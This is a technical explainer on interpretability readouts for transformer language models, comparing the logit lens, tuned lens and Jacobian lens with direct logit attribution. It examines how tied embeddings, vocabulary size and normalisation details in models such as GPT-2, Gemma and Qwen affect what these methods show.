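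A control prompt separates these cases better than any formula. If "Paris" ranks 50th after "The capital of France is" and 60th after a sentence about gardening, its rank depends mostly on the token, not the prompt. Ni and Zou use the same principle when they subtract the rate for an unrelated name. This comparison is most convincing when the two names are about equally common and have the same number of tokens.

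## What do tuned lenses correct, and why were they needed?

A control prompt can show that a lens favours certain tokens regardless of the text, but it doesn't fix the lens. Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in 2023 as an attempted fix. It gives each layer its own learned correction, called a translator, which is applied before the model's unchanged final normalisation and $W_U$.

### What the logit lens leaves out

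The final vector is the vector at layer $\ell$ plus everything that the later layers add:

$$h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} f_k$$

The logit lens replaces this sum with zero. This does little harm if the later updates are small, or if they point in different directions on different texts and average out. But if they add up to nearly the same vector on every text, the lens omits a nearly constant vector that was present in the inputs $W_U$ was trained on.

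The remedy is to add a constant vector, $b_\ell$, before decoding. The natural choice is the average of the missing sum, which gives the vectors at layer $\ell$ the same mean as the final vectors. This could help with two problems described earlier. The constant can cancel the offset in GPT-Neo's stream that favours the same few tokens at every position, or supply a component that middle-layer vectors may lack and that normally keeps untrained tokens out of the top ranks.

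Adding a constant vector cannot correct representational drift, where different layers encode the same information in different directions. In nostalgebraist's imaginary network, which rotates the stream at every layer, adding a single vector would not make the middle layers readable, but multiplying by the inverse of the rotation would. Belrose and colleagues therefore also multiply the stream by a learned $d \times d$ matrix, $A_\ell$.

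"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" reports signs of drift in Pythia 12B, based on comparing the covariance matrices of different layers, which record how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. Layers that were further apart had less similar covariances, and the last layer often differed sharply from the ones before it. Pythia's embeddings are untied, and the paper shows no such comparison for a tied model, so the result doesn't show whether tying slows drift.

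The smooth pattern appeared only after they removed two outlier dimensions, which enter at layer 4 and dominate the covariance from there on. Outlier dimensions can distort a readout through the final normalisation. If 5,119 of Pythia 12B's 5,120 coordinates had a size of about 1 and the last had a size of 500, the root mean square would be about 7, so the normalisation would shrink every ordinary coordinate sevenfold. A 14-logit lead that those coordinates gave "Paris" over its nearest rival would fall to 2. The outlier also adds its own fixed pattern to the logits. A model can remove an outlier in its last layers, but the logit lens decodes the vector before then. $A_\ell$ can shrink the outlier before the vector is decoded.

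With both corrections, the tuned lens is

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell A_\ell + b_\ell)\,W_U\big)$$

### How the translators learn

Training adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise the KL divergence from the model's final distribution to the lens's distribution. The loss doesn't use the actual next token, so a translator can't reduce it by learning facts about the text that aren't reflected in the model's own predictions.

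Each translator starts as the identity, with $A_\ell = I$ and $b_\ell = 0$, so the untrained lens is a logit lens. Belrose and colleagues then trained the translators for 250 steps of gradient descent on about 262,000 tokens per step, or 66 million in total. Where they could, they used held-out text from the model's own training distribution. Training a full set of translators took less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

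The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens across the models tested, including those where the logit lens had failed. With the tuned lens, Halawi and colleagues' finding that misleading examples in the prompt reduce accuracy less in early layers also held for BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models. In all three, accuracy with misleading examples peaked at about 0.4 to 0.45 in an early layer and fell to chance by the last layer.

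The tuned lens also removed most of the logit lens's bias on GPT-Neo 2.7B. Both lenses in that comparison kept the model's last layer, which was nostalgebraist's partial fix for GPT-Neo, so that fix had not eliminated the bias.

Belrose and colleagues worried about bias because people may read a lens's outputs across layers as a belief that the model updates on new evidence. Rational beliefs don't change in a predictable direction, since an agent that could foresee the change would make it immediately. But anyone who knows a lens's bias can predict that tokens the lens gives too little probability at layer 10 will gain probability by the final layer.

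A lens could reach lower perplexity by using different information from the model. To check whether the tuned lens does this, Belrose and colleagues searched layer 18 of Pythia 410M for the directions whose removal most changed the lens's output. They then removed the same directions from the model's residual stream and ran the remaining layers. The directions that mattered most to the lens also tended to matter most to the model (rank correlation 0.89), and they found none that strongly affected the lens but not the model.

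They also tested the assumption that each layer improves on the prediction so far, which is the basis for reading predictions from middle layers. In Pythia 6.9B, every layer's update had a component in the direction that lowers the loss at least 95% of the time. The cosine similarity between the update and that direction never exceeded 0.05 in magnitude, but this is far more than chance would give. Deleting any single layer except the first hardly affected the loss. The first layer's importance resembles the informal report that GPT-2 can't do without its first MLP, but Pythia has no shared embedding and unembedding matrix to correct for.

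### Where tying and vocabulary size come in

Belrose and colleagues cite nonzero average updates, drift and outlier dimensions as reasons for the tuned lens, all of which can occur in both tied and untied models. They don't give tying as a reason. The models whose failures they list are all tied, so the tuned lens is very unlikely to have been a response to untied embeddings.

A translator does have one effect that is specific to tied models. At the input, the lens reads the embedding directly, so apart from the constant and the normalisation its table of scores is

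$$D = W_E\,A_0\,W_U$$

In a tied model this becomes $W_E A_0 W_E^{\top}$, and since $A_0$ need not be symmetric, the table need not be either. Take the earlier example in which the tied vectors are $(2, 0)$ for "Barack" and $(1, 2)$ for "Obama", and set

$$A_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -0.5 & -0.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

The "Barack" vector becomes $(0, 2)$, which scores 4 for "Obama" and 0 for "Barack". The "Obama" vector becomes $(-1, 0.5)$, which scores −2 for "Barack" and 0 for "Obama". These scores match those of the untied version. A tuned lens can therefore read word order from a tied embedding, though the direct path can't express it.

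Vocabulary size mattered to Belrose and colleagues because it determines how many weights a classifier needs. Earlier researchers had trained a complete new classifier for each layer of an image model. Doing the same for a language model would require a new unembedding matrix of $|V| \times d$ weights per layer, whereas a translator's matrix has only $d \times d$. In BLOOM 560M, an unembedding matrix has 257 million weights and a translator's matrix has about 1 million. New unembedding matrices for all 24 layers would hold over 6 billion weights, eleven times as many as the model itself.

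The reduction is a factor of $|V|/d$, which is 245 for BLOOM 560M but about 8 for Llama 2 7B. Belrose and colleagues also found that training a new unembedding takes many more steps and larger batches, and often results in worse perplexity.

The tuned lens reuses $W_U$, so it is still limited by the vocabulary. "Reykjavik" can't appear in a readout if the vocabulary has only "Rey", and five variants of one word can still fill the top five places.

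### Do tied models pay a penalty at the first layer?

Lopardo and colleagues found higher tuned-lens divergence in their tied models and concluded that tying makes the first layers contribute less. The table adds a comparison they don't make, between their figures at the input and the worst score a uniform guess could get.

| Tied / untied model | Tied (bits) | Untied (bits) | Uniform guess, at most (bits) |
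|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B / OLMo-1B-0724 | 9.2 | 7.0 | 15.6 |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B / Pythia-2.8B | 17 | 7 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-4B / Qwen3-8B | 25 | 12 | 17.2 |

The direction of the divergence might explain why the tied GPT-Neo and Qwen3 lenses do worse than a uniform guess. Lopardo and colleagues' description of the loss doesn't make the direction clear, and the reverse divergence has no upper limit for a uniform guess. A mix-up of units wouldn't explain the result, because if the figures were in nats, the limits would be 10.8 and 11.9, and the lenses would exceed them by even more.

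A uniform guess is also a low bar. A translator can ignore its input, set $A_\ell$ to zero and use $b_\ell$ to give each token roughly its average probability over many texts. If $p$ is the model's output and $\bar p$ is its average, this lens has an expected divergence of

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\bar p)\big] = H(\bar p) - \mathbb{E}\big[H(p)\big]$$

The entropy of English token frequencies is around 10 or 11 bits, and a model of this size is uncertain by about 4 bits per token on average. A lens that ignored its input and always predicted those frequencies would therefore diverge from the model's output by roughly 6 or 7 bits, depending on the text. By this estimate, the untied OLMo and Pythia lenses do about as well as a lens that ignores its input, and the other four do much worse.

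A well-trained translator should beat that score, because the input vector identifies the current token, which helps predict the next one. Even the 2.2-bit gap between the two OLMo models may therefore reflect how far the translators' training had progressed.

The curves at later layers raise the same doubt. GPT-Neo's disadvantage grew to 15 bits just after the input, then shrank. In both Qwen3 models, the divergence rose again in the final layers, where a translator that stayed at the identity would already be nearly right.

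Lopardo and colleagues trained the translators for the same number of steps in each pair, which may put the tied models at a disadvantage. If the translators start at the identity, as Belrose and colleagues' do, the untrained lens at the input decodes the raw embedding. The result is close to noise in an untied model, but in most tied models it is a near-certain prediction that the current token will repeat. If that token's logit is 20 above all the others, the lens gives every other token a probability of about two in a billion, which is a surprisal of about 29 bits. Subtracting the model's own uncertainty of about 4 bits leaves a starting divergence of around 25 bits. GPT-Neo's raw embeddings instead decode to one fixed token, which is just as wrong. The tied translators would therefore have more error to correct in the same number of steps.

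Chang and Bergen fitted a linear map between the input and output matrices that works much like $A_0$, so their bigram experiments partly test whether tied embeddings are harder to translate into next-token predictions. With that map, tied GPT-2 small matched real bigrams far better than untied Pythia 160M did, a model of similar size, and almost as well as the much larger Pythia 1B. This suggests that tying does not make embeddings much harder to translate.

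Lopardo and colleagues' conclusion may still be right, but supporting it would require training the translators until the loss stops falling and showing that the results beat the constant guess $\bar p$.

### The Jacobian lens

A tuned lens can also be too good at predicting the output to show a model's intermediate steps. Suppose a model completes "the animal that spins webs has" by computing "spider" before "eight". Training rewards the lens for showing "eight" as early as possible, which doesn't help a researcher who wants to see "spider".

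Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, proposed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, for this purpose. The work comes from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Their lens replaces the translator with an average derivative:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{JLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell J_\ell^{\top})\,W_U\big)$$

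The derivative measures how much a tiny change to the stream at position $t$ and layer $\ell$ would alter the final vector at position $t'$. The average covers the same position and all later ones, across 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each. A token ranks high in the readout if the current vector tends, over many contexts, to make the model produce that token now or later. Setting $J_\ell = I$ gives back the logit lens. (For Claude Sonnet 4.5 they stopped at the second-to-last layer, because the last one sometimes added noise.)

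A small example shows why a derivative and a learned map can disagree. Let $x$ be the amount of "spider" in the stream, which is 0 in half of all texts and 2 in the other half. A later layer adds 10 units of "eight" whenever $x$ is above 1, and "spider" itself passes through unchanged. The best linear prediction of "eight" from $x$ has a slope of 5, so a lens fitted to the outcome turns $x = 2$ into 10 units of "eight" and 2 of "spider". But a tiny change to $x$ near 0 or 2 doesn't change whether the layer adds "eight", so the average derivative for "eight" is zero, and the J-lens shows only 2 units of "spider".

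*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which an outside researcher wrote at Anthropic's invitation, explains the difference similarly. The reviewer slightly overstates the case by concluding that the Jacobian adds no further processing. If the later layer had added 5 units of "eight" for every unit of "spider", both lenses would have shown "eight".

The J-lens also has no term corresponding to $b_\ell$. A linear approximation to the remaining layers would include the constant $\bar h_L - \bar h_\ell J_\ell^{\top}$, where the bars mark averages, but the J-lens omits it. The J-lens corrects for drift but does not account for the average of the missing updates.

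| | Logit lens | Tuned lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector before the final normalisation | $h_\ell$ | $h_\ell A_\ell + b_\ell$ | $h_\ell J_\ell^{\top}$ |
| Source of the correction | none | training to match the final output | average derivative |
| Replaces the average later update | no | yes | no |
| Corrects for drift | no | yes | yes, to first order |
| Extra numbers per layer | 0 | $d^2 + d$ | $d^2$ |

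The missing constant may partly explain why the J-lens was the worst of the three at matching Sonnet 4.5's next-token predictions. Through most of the network, its KL divergence was higher than even the logit lens's. Averaging over later positions probably also worsens the match, because it favours words that the model may say several tokens from now. Gurnee and colleagues don't regard the poor match as a defect, because the lens isn't meant to predict the next token.

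Their main test used six sets of prompts that require an intermediate idea found in neither the prompt nor the predicted next token. They counted how often the idea appeared near the top of the readout at any layer. The J-lens did best on all six sets, and the tuned lens did worst overall. The J-lens's lead over the logit lens was small on two sets, one of them made up of multi-step factual questions. The tuned lens almost never found the intermediate idea on two sets where the next token was a full stop or a line break.

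In one example, the answer was "red" and the intermediate idea was Mars. The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and then "red", but it gave fragments such as "vah" in the first 58% of the layers. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through, with "Mars" lower in the list, if it appeared at all. By design, this kind of test penalises a lens for showing the output early, which the tuned lens is trained to do.

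The interventions don't depend on which words a lens displays. In the multi-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate idea changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the logit lens or tuned lens direction.

Correcting for drift may account for less of the J-lens's advantage than the formula suggests. The reviewer points out that the J-lens beat the logit lens only mildly when Gurnee and colleagues averaged over effects on the current position alone. Most of the gain came from including effects on later positions. A word like "basketball" is an unlikely next token after "Michael Jordan", but it may well be relevant a few words later.

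### Tests on open models

Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's architecture, so these results can't separate tied models from untied ones. Smaller tests on open models can, at least roughly.

*JLence*, an independent reproduction on GitHub, asked four models for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands and tracked the rank of "Paris".

| Model | Embeddings | J-lens rank | Logit lens rank in the middle layers | Logit lens catches up |
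|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | tied | 2–4 at layers 7–13 | 173–7,962 | layer 22 of 28 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | untied | 11–61 at layers 8–10 | 50,000–120,000 | layer 22 of 28 |
| Gemma 2 2B | tied | about 89 at layers 7–8 | 5,000–192,000 | layer 18 of 26 |
| Gemma 2 9B | tied | first by layer 25 | 4,000–150,000 | layer 31 of 42 |

A random token would have an average rank of about 76,000 in Qwen2.5 and 128,000 in Gemma 2. The logit lens was therefore close to useless in the middle of three of these models, two of which are tied. The tied Qwen2.5 1.5B was the easiest to read, but also the smallest. These results come from a single prompt, and the Eiffel Tower is so closely linked with Paris that a high rank needn't mean the model had worked out the country first. A question about the tower with a different answer would be a useful control.

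*JLence* measured how often each lens's top token matched the model's own on ordinary text. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5 1.5B, the logit lens matched at least as often as the J-lens. In Qwen2.5 7B, the J-lens matched more often, with 10.7% against the logit lens's 2.7% at layer 19. *JLence* attributes the change to model size, but the smaller model has tied embeddings and the larger one doesn't, so comparing them can't separate the effect of size from that of tying. Gemma 2 9B also has tied embeddings, and the J-lens still matched more often from layers 19 to 26, with 11–14% against 6–8%. This favours size over tying as the explanation, though Gemma differs from Qwen in many other ways.

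In the informal experiment mentioned earlier, the J-lens did badly on the much smaller GPT-2. It ranked the model's eventual top token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. It was also worse at predicting tokens up to five places ahead, where it should have had an advantage. The experimenter estimated the derivatives from 30 passages, but using 150 made little difference.

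Leaving out the first 32 positions of each passage helped more. It improved the typical early-layer rank from about 8,300 to about 400, which was still far behind the logit lens. The first tokens of a text often have unusually long vectors, which can distort an average, so the reviewer's replication skipped the first four.

That replication used Qwen3.6 27B and 25 passages. The J-lens found intermediate ideas in the multilingual and misspelling tasks but not in poetry or arithmetic. In the factual questions, replacing the intermediate idea changed the output less than directly replacing the answer, so the test could not show that the model used the intermediate step. The reviewer suspects the facts were too easy and acknowledges that some failures may be experimental mistakes.

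In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) trained a small adapter to turn images into vectors that a text-only model can take in. These vectors were no closer to any row of the embedding matrix than random vectors were. In GLM-5.2, a model with 743 billion parameters and 78 layers, the J-lens distinguished dogs from cats at the matching image positions starting at the first layer. The logit lens was unreliable until about layer 50, and before about layer 45 it ranked "dog" above "cat" even on pictures of cats.

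The same test gave a different result for three Qwen3 models. In the tied 4B model, the J-lens worked only in the last layers. In the untied 8B and 14B models, it was weak and got weaker with depth. In all three, the logit lens was the better readout in late layers. Lee and colleagues caution that GLM differs from the Qwen3 models in family and training as well as size.

Tying does not predict which lens performs better in these tests. The J-lens beat the logit lens in the middle of tied Gemma 2 9B but did worse than it in tied GPT-2, and it did well in untied Qwen2.5 7B but poorly in untied Qwen3 8B. Model size predicts the results somewhat better, with several exceptions. The quality of the averaged Jacobian may also matter. For the full Jacobian of Gemma 2 9B, *JLence* recommends using about 128 tokens of text to save memory, a thousandth of what Gurnee and colleagues used. Gurnee and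 colleagues found that ten passages were enough to beat the other lenses on Sonnet 4.5, but nobody has shown that this holds for small models.

### What a learned lens can hide

A translator removes differences that a researcher might want to study. Under the logit lens, BLOOM often returns the input token, which is a poor guide to the model's prediction but does show that the residual stream contains the input embedding. A tuned lens trained to predict the next token learns to suppress the embedding in its readout, even though later layers can still read it. Two models that treat their input embeddings very differently could therefore have nearly identical tuned-lens readouts.

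The learned constant $b_\ell$ can also produce a plausible readout on its own. When Gurnee and colleagues compared the tuned and logit lenses in the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the two had nearly the same directions for each token, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9. Removing $b_\ell$ reduced the divergence between their readouts to nearly zero, so the tuned lens's improvement in prediction at those layers had almost nothing to do with the text. Anyone can check for this by decoding a layer's average vector and seeing how much of the readout remains.

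Belrose and colleagues found a related problem when they decoded a small Pythia model's weights and scored each list of top tokens by how similar the words were to one another. For one set of MLP weights, the average score was 0.080 with the logit lens and 0.163 with the tuned lens. The tuned lens raised the score of randomly shuffled weights about as much, from 0.069 to 0.153, so it made even noise look more coherent. With either lens, the real weights scored only about 0.01 higher than the shuffled ones.

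They write that the tuned lens consistently widened this margin, but their figures show a wider margin for only five of the eight kinds of weights they tested. They also report much less improvement in larger models.

Learned lenses can't show ideas that have no single token, however well they correct the stream. The reviewer noticed that on ambiguous sentences, the J-lens for Qwen3.6 27B often gave single Chinese tokens that mean "what does it mean". Subtracting those tokens' directions from the stream made the model worse at recognising puns and wordplay, which suggests that the model uses them, though the result is preliminary. The reviewer suspects that English-centred models represent the same idea, but their vocabularies have no single token for it, so a lens would show fragments or nothing recognisable. Someone comparing these models with Qwen could then mistake a gap in the vocabulary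 for a difference in how the models process text.

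## How do tying and vocabulary size change direct logit attribution?

The logit lens and its learned variants decode the residual stream at a chosen layer. Direct logit attribution splits the final residual stream into contributions from each source. Its arithmetic works even if the middle layers don't share the output's coordinates, because the vector it splits is the one the model multiplies by $W_U$. But tying affects how much of that vector comes from the input embedding, and vocabulary size affects which tokens a researcher can score and which "average token" to compare them with.

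### Splitting a logit into parts

At "is" in "The capital of France is", the final vector is the input embedding plus everything that the attention heads and MLPs wrote at that position. Call those outputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{n} x_k$$

The final normalisation gets in the way, because it divides by a number that depends on the whole vector. On any one prompt, though, that number is fixed, so a researcher can record it and use it for every part. Write $\rho$ for the divisor, $g$ for the learned gain and $\odot$ for entry-by-entry multiplication. With RMSNorm, the logit of token $j$ is

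$$z_j = \frac{(g \odot h_0)\cdot u_j}{\rho} + \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{(g \odot x_k)\cdot u_j}{\rho}$$

and each term is one part's direct contribution. With LayerNorm, each part first loses its own mean, and the learned bias adds a constant that belongs to no component. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, divide the terms further. A head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to, so "France" can get its own share, and an MLP's output is a sum over neurons.

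Papers that use direct logit attribution treat the normalisation differently. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) leaves it out of the derivation, while *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) keeps the gain and a fixed divisor. Leaving out the divisor $\rho$ rescales all the contributions on a prompt equally, which makes prompts hard to compare. Leaving out the gain $g$ is worse, since it can change which component contributes most.

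*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* calls the fixed divisor an approximation. The split is exact apart from rounding for the run that supplied the divisor, as long as it includes every term. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) added up the parts of a logit difference in two models and compared each sum with the model's actual value. The mean error was 0.045 nats in Qwen3-4B and 0.048 in SmolLM3-3B.

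A component's contribution only approximates the effect of removing that component, because removal also changes the divisor. Suppose the final vector has length 10 and one component wrote a vector of length 6 at right angles to the rest. Without that component, the length is 8, so the divisor falls by a fifth and every other contribution grows by a quarter. If the component supplied 1 of a 4-point lead for "Paris", the fixed-divisor sum predicts a lead of 3 without it, but the actual lead would be 3.75, even if no later component's output changed.

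Some neurons act almost entirely through the divisor. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studies "entropy neurons", which write in directions that $W_U$ maps to nearly zero. These neurons make the final vector longer, which increases the divisor, shrinks all the logits and leaves the model less confident. Direct logit attribution gives them scores near zero.

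### A large score can mean very little

Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit does not change the probabilities. For example, if a vocabulary has three tokens, a head might add 3.0 to the logit of "Paris", 2.8 to "Rome" and 2.9 to "London". Subtracting the shared 2.9 leaves contributions of +0.1, −0.1 and 0, so the head hardly favours "Paris", although its contribution of 3.0 looks large.

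One remedy is to centre $W_U$ by subtracting the average column, $\bar u$, from every column. Another is to split a logit difference by projecting each part onto $u_{\text{Paris}} - u_{\text{Rome}}$. The average column cancels in the subtraction, so with either remedy the head adds 0.2 to the lead of "Paris" over "Rome". TransformerLens centres $W_U$ by default. According to a comment in its source code (*Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py*), people will then be "less misled by components that just add something to every logit".

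The shared amount is $(g \odot x_k)\cdot\bar u/\rho$, so it depends partly on the length of the average column. In GPT-Neo, an extreme case, a typical token's score with itself is 130 before normalisation. About 121 of that comes from the large offset described earlier, and centring removes that part.

GPT-2 has a smaller offset. A commenter on *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo* reports an average cosine similarity of 0.225 between GPT-2 Small's token vectors. Rescaled to length 1, these vectors have a mean of length $\sqrt{0.225} \approx 0.47$, compared with about 0.96 for GPT-Neo. Raw attributions from the two models aren't comparable, even though both tie their embeddings. An untied model's unembedding can also have a large average column, but its input embeddings need not contain the same offset. In a tied model, the offset appears on both sides of the product, which produces the 121.

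Centring also makes the score depend on the vocabulary. Suppose a component adds 2 to the logit of every English token and nothing to the others. In a model whose vocabulary is 80% English, the average is 1.6 and the centred score for "Paris" is +0.4. In a model with a larger, more multilingual vocabulary that is only 30% English, the average is 0.6 and the score is +1.4. In both models, the component raises the logits of "Paris" and "Rome" equally, so it doesn't affect the choice between them.

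Weighting the average by the model's own probabilities avoids this. With the divisor fixed, the rate at which $\log p_y$ changes as component $k$ grows is

$$\frac{g \odot x_k}{\rho}\cdot\Big(u_y - \sum_j p_j u_j\Big)$$

If nearly all the probability is already on English tokens, the component scores close to zero with either vocabulary.

A logit difference is the simplest choice for comparing models because it uses only two columns. However, it explains only the model's preference between those two tokens. A head that raises the logits of all European capitals equally contributes zero to the difference between "Paris" and "Rome", though it may be the reason the model names a capital at all.

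### How tying changes the embedding's contribution

The embedding term, $h_0$, is easy to forget because it comes from no layer. In a tied model, it includes the current token's score for itself, which other components have to cancel or outweigh. The table shows the effect on an attribution using the earlier "Barack" and "Obama" example. It ignores normalisation and splits the logit lead of "Obama" over "Barack" when the current token is "Barack".

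| Part | Tied | Untied |
|---|---|---|
| Input embedding | −2 | +4 |
| Layer | +4 | 0 |
| Total | +2 | +4 |

Both models predict "Obama". In the tied model, the layer's score is twice the total and the embedding's score is negative. In the untied model, the embedding accounts for the whole total. The layer does contribute more in the tied model, but half of its contribution offsets the embedding's contribution to "Barack". The tied model's layer has a score of −2 on the logit of "Barack" alone, so a researcher who didn't know about tying might conclude that the layer suppresses names.

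Self-prediction mostly doesn't affect a logit difference when the current token is neither of the two answers. At "is", for example, it contributes to the logit for "is", not to the difference between "Paris" and "Rome". The embedding of "is" can still affect that difference if it overlaps more with one city name than the other. Self-prediction matters most in repetition tasks, where the current token is one of the candidates.

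GPT-2 Small provides some evidence about where the correction happens. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall and colleagues replaced each attention head's direct contribution with its average and measured how much the loss rose. The rise was below 0.05 for all but one head in layers 0 to 8, but above 0.05 for ten of the twelve heads in layer 10. Individual early heads therefore contribute little of importance directly to the logits. Any large negative scores early in GPT-2 are more likely to come from the early MLPs, which fits the evidence about MLP0. Adding the embedding and MLP0 scores and treating the sum as one term is a sensible precaution. In the toy example, this gives both models a positive score, +2 for the tied model and +4 for the untied one.

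Gao and Gao's figures for Qwen3-4B, which is also tied, show how small the early contribution to a logit difference can be. Their prompts list example sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" for pleasant ones and "bar" for complaints, and end with a new sentence and an arrow. The correct label's logit was higher than the wrong one's by 0.68 nats on average. Attention in layers 30 to 35 contributed 0.66, attention in layers 21 to 29 contributed 0.14, and the late MLPs contributed −0.11. That leaves about −0.01 for the embedding and everything else, although this remainder could include larger terms that cancel. The current token was the arrow, which is neither label, so its score with itself did not affect the difference.

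*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) applied direct attribution to heads in both tied and untied models. Each model was given a long text with a fact hidden in it and a question whose answer required understanding the fact rather than copying it. Each head's score was its contribution to the answer's logit from the positions of the fact, minus its contribution from an equal length of other text. The subtraction removes any amount that a head adds regardless of position, but not an amount that it adds to every token's logit only when it attends to the fact, so centring would still help.

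Disabling the 50 highest-scoring heads made answers almost worthless in five of the six models. Compared with scoring heads by attention weights alone, using $W_U$ found heads whose loss did more damage in Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Gemma 3 12B. It made little difference in Qwen3-14B and OLMo 3.1 32B, and did worse in Gemma 3 27B when 20 or more heads were disabled. The two Gemma models are tied and gave opposite results, so tying alone doesn't determine whether projecting onto $W_U$ helps.

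None of these studies reports the embedding's score for the current token in an untied Llama or in Gemma. This score would be the most direct measurement of what tying adds, and anyone with the weights could compute it from the first term of the formula.

### What do the parts add up to in Gemma?

Code that splits GPT-2's logits correctly can give wrong answers on Gemma, partly because Gemma multiplies each token's row $e_i$ of $W_E$ by $\sqrt d$ before the first layer. In Gemma 2 9B, $d = 3{,}584$, so $h_0 \approx 59.9\,e_i$. This factor sets the embedding's size relative to what the layers add, and a script that omits it makes the embedding term about 60 times too small. The final normalisation would cancel the factor if the layers added nothing.

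Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 also normalise the output of every attention block and MLP before adding it to the stream. GPT-2 and Llama normalise only the input to each block. For a head in Gemma, the raw output is therefore not what reaches the stream. Let $a$ be one head's output and $s$ the sum over all heads in its layer. The head's contribution to the logit of $j$ is

$$\frac{\big[(1+w_f)\odot(1+w_s)\odot a\big]\cdot u_j}{\rho\;\mathrm{rms}(s)}$$

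where $w_s$ and $w_f$ are the learned weights of the normalisation after the block and of the final one. A researcher has to hold two divisors fixed instead of one. The second differs between layers, so a head with a small raw output can still have a large contribution if its whole layer writes little. The defining formula that Gema and colleagues give contains neither divisor. If their code follows it literally, it could misjudge Gemma heads from different layers relative to each other.

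Gemma also stores each gain as an offset $w$ from 1, so the gain is $1+w$, and a stored weight of −0.2 means a gain of 0.8. Using $w$ directly would shrink that coordinate and reverse its sign.

Finally, Gemma 2 applies a soft cap, $30\tanh(x/30)$, which turns logits of 20 and 25 into 17.5 and 20.5. The components' contributions add up to the gap of 5 before the cap, but the probabilities depend on the gap of about 3 after it. Researchers who apply direct logit attribution to Gemma 2 should state that the contributions refer to the logits before the cap.

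Because of the cap, a component that adds the same amount to every token's logit also changes Gemma 2's probabilities. The cap's curve flattens for large logits, so shifting both logits equally changes the gap between them. Subtracting 5 from both logits before the cap gives 15 and 20, which the cap turns into 13.9 and 17.5. The gap after the cap is then 3.6 instead of 3.0. The same token still ranks first, but its probability can change.

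TransformerLens therefore refuses to centre $W_U$ in a model with a cap. It also refuses to fold the normalisation gains into neighbouring matrices for OLMo 2, which normalises the outputs of its blocks instead of their inputs. With the default settings, the matrix that the library calls $W_U$ then differs between models:

| Model | Includes the final gain? | Centred? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | yes | yes |
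| Gemma 2 | yes | no |
| OLMo 2 | no | yes |

The same line of code, which multiplies a head's output by this matrix, gives three different quantities. The library logs an easily missed warning when it changes a setting. Splitting a logit difference solves the centring problem in every row, but OLMo 2 still requires applying the gain manually.

*JLence* reports that its readout of the last residual vector, which includes the $1+w$ gain, the tied matrix and the cap, matches the model's own logits exactly in two Gemma 2 models. This match doesn't test how the vector is divided into contributions from heads and MLPs. One can check that division by adding up all the parts and comparing the sum with the model's logits, as Gao and Gao did. For Gemma 2, the comparison must use the logits before the cap.

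### One prompt under three tokenizers

This kind of work usually uses a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced how GPT-2 Small solves this task, partly by projecting each head's output onto the columns of $W_U$ for the two names. GPT-2, Llama 3 and Gemma each have a single token for " Mary" and another for " John", including the leading space, so the same comparison is possible in all three, even though their vocabularies range from 50,257 to 256,000 tokens.

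The current token is " to", and we want to split the logit of " Mary" minus the logit of " John". The difference between the two output columns is $\Delta = u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}}$.

| | GPT-2 Small | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | tied | untied | tied |
| Starting vector | $e_{\text{to}}$ plus a position vector | $e_{\text{to}}$ | $59.9\,e_{\text{to}}$ |
| Where $\Delta$ comes from | the input table | a separate matrix | the input table |
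| Extra constant | final bias times $\Delta$ | none | none |
| Divisors for a head | one | one | two |
| The parts add up to | the logit difference | the logit difference | the difference before the cap |

Neither name is " to", so no column includes a self-prediction score. The embedding can still favour one name slightly, because $e_{\text{to}}$ is unlikely to be exactly perpendicular to $\Delta$. Swapping the two names throughout the prompt makes " John" the right answer, and the embedding's contribution to it changes sign while staying about the same size. The effect therefore nearly cancels when the two prompts are averaged.

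Suppose the embedding and bias favour " Mary" by 0.8 and the heads favour the correct name by 2.5. The correct name leads by 3.3 in the first prompt and by 1.7 in the swapped one. The average is 2.5, the heads' contribution. I would average over swapped prompts in any comparison between tied and untied models, because this removes the constant part of the embedding term without the need to measure it.

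Unlike these names, many answers span more than one token. *Copy Suppression* gives the example of "Berkeley", which GPT-2 splits into "Ber" and "keley" when no space comes before it. If a factual prompt about India has the answer "New Delhi" and the comparison is "New York", both answers start with the token " New". The difference is then zero for every component in the model, even though the components may still distinguish the two cities.

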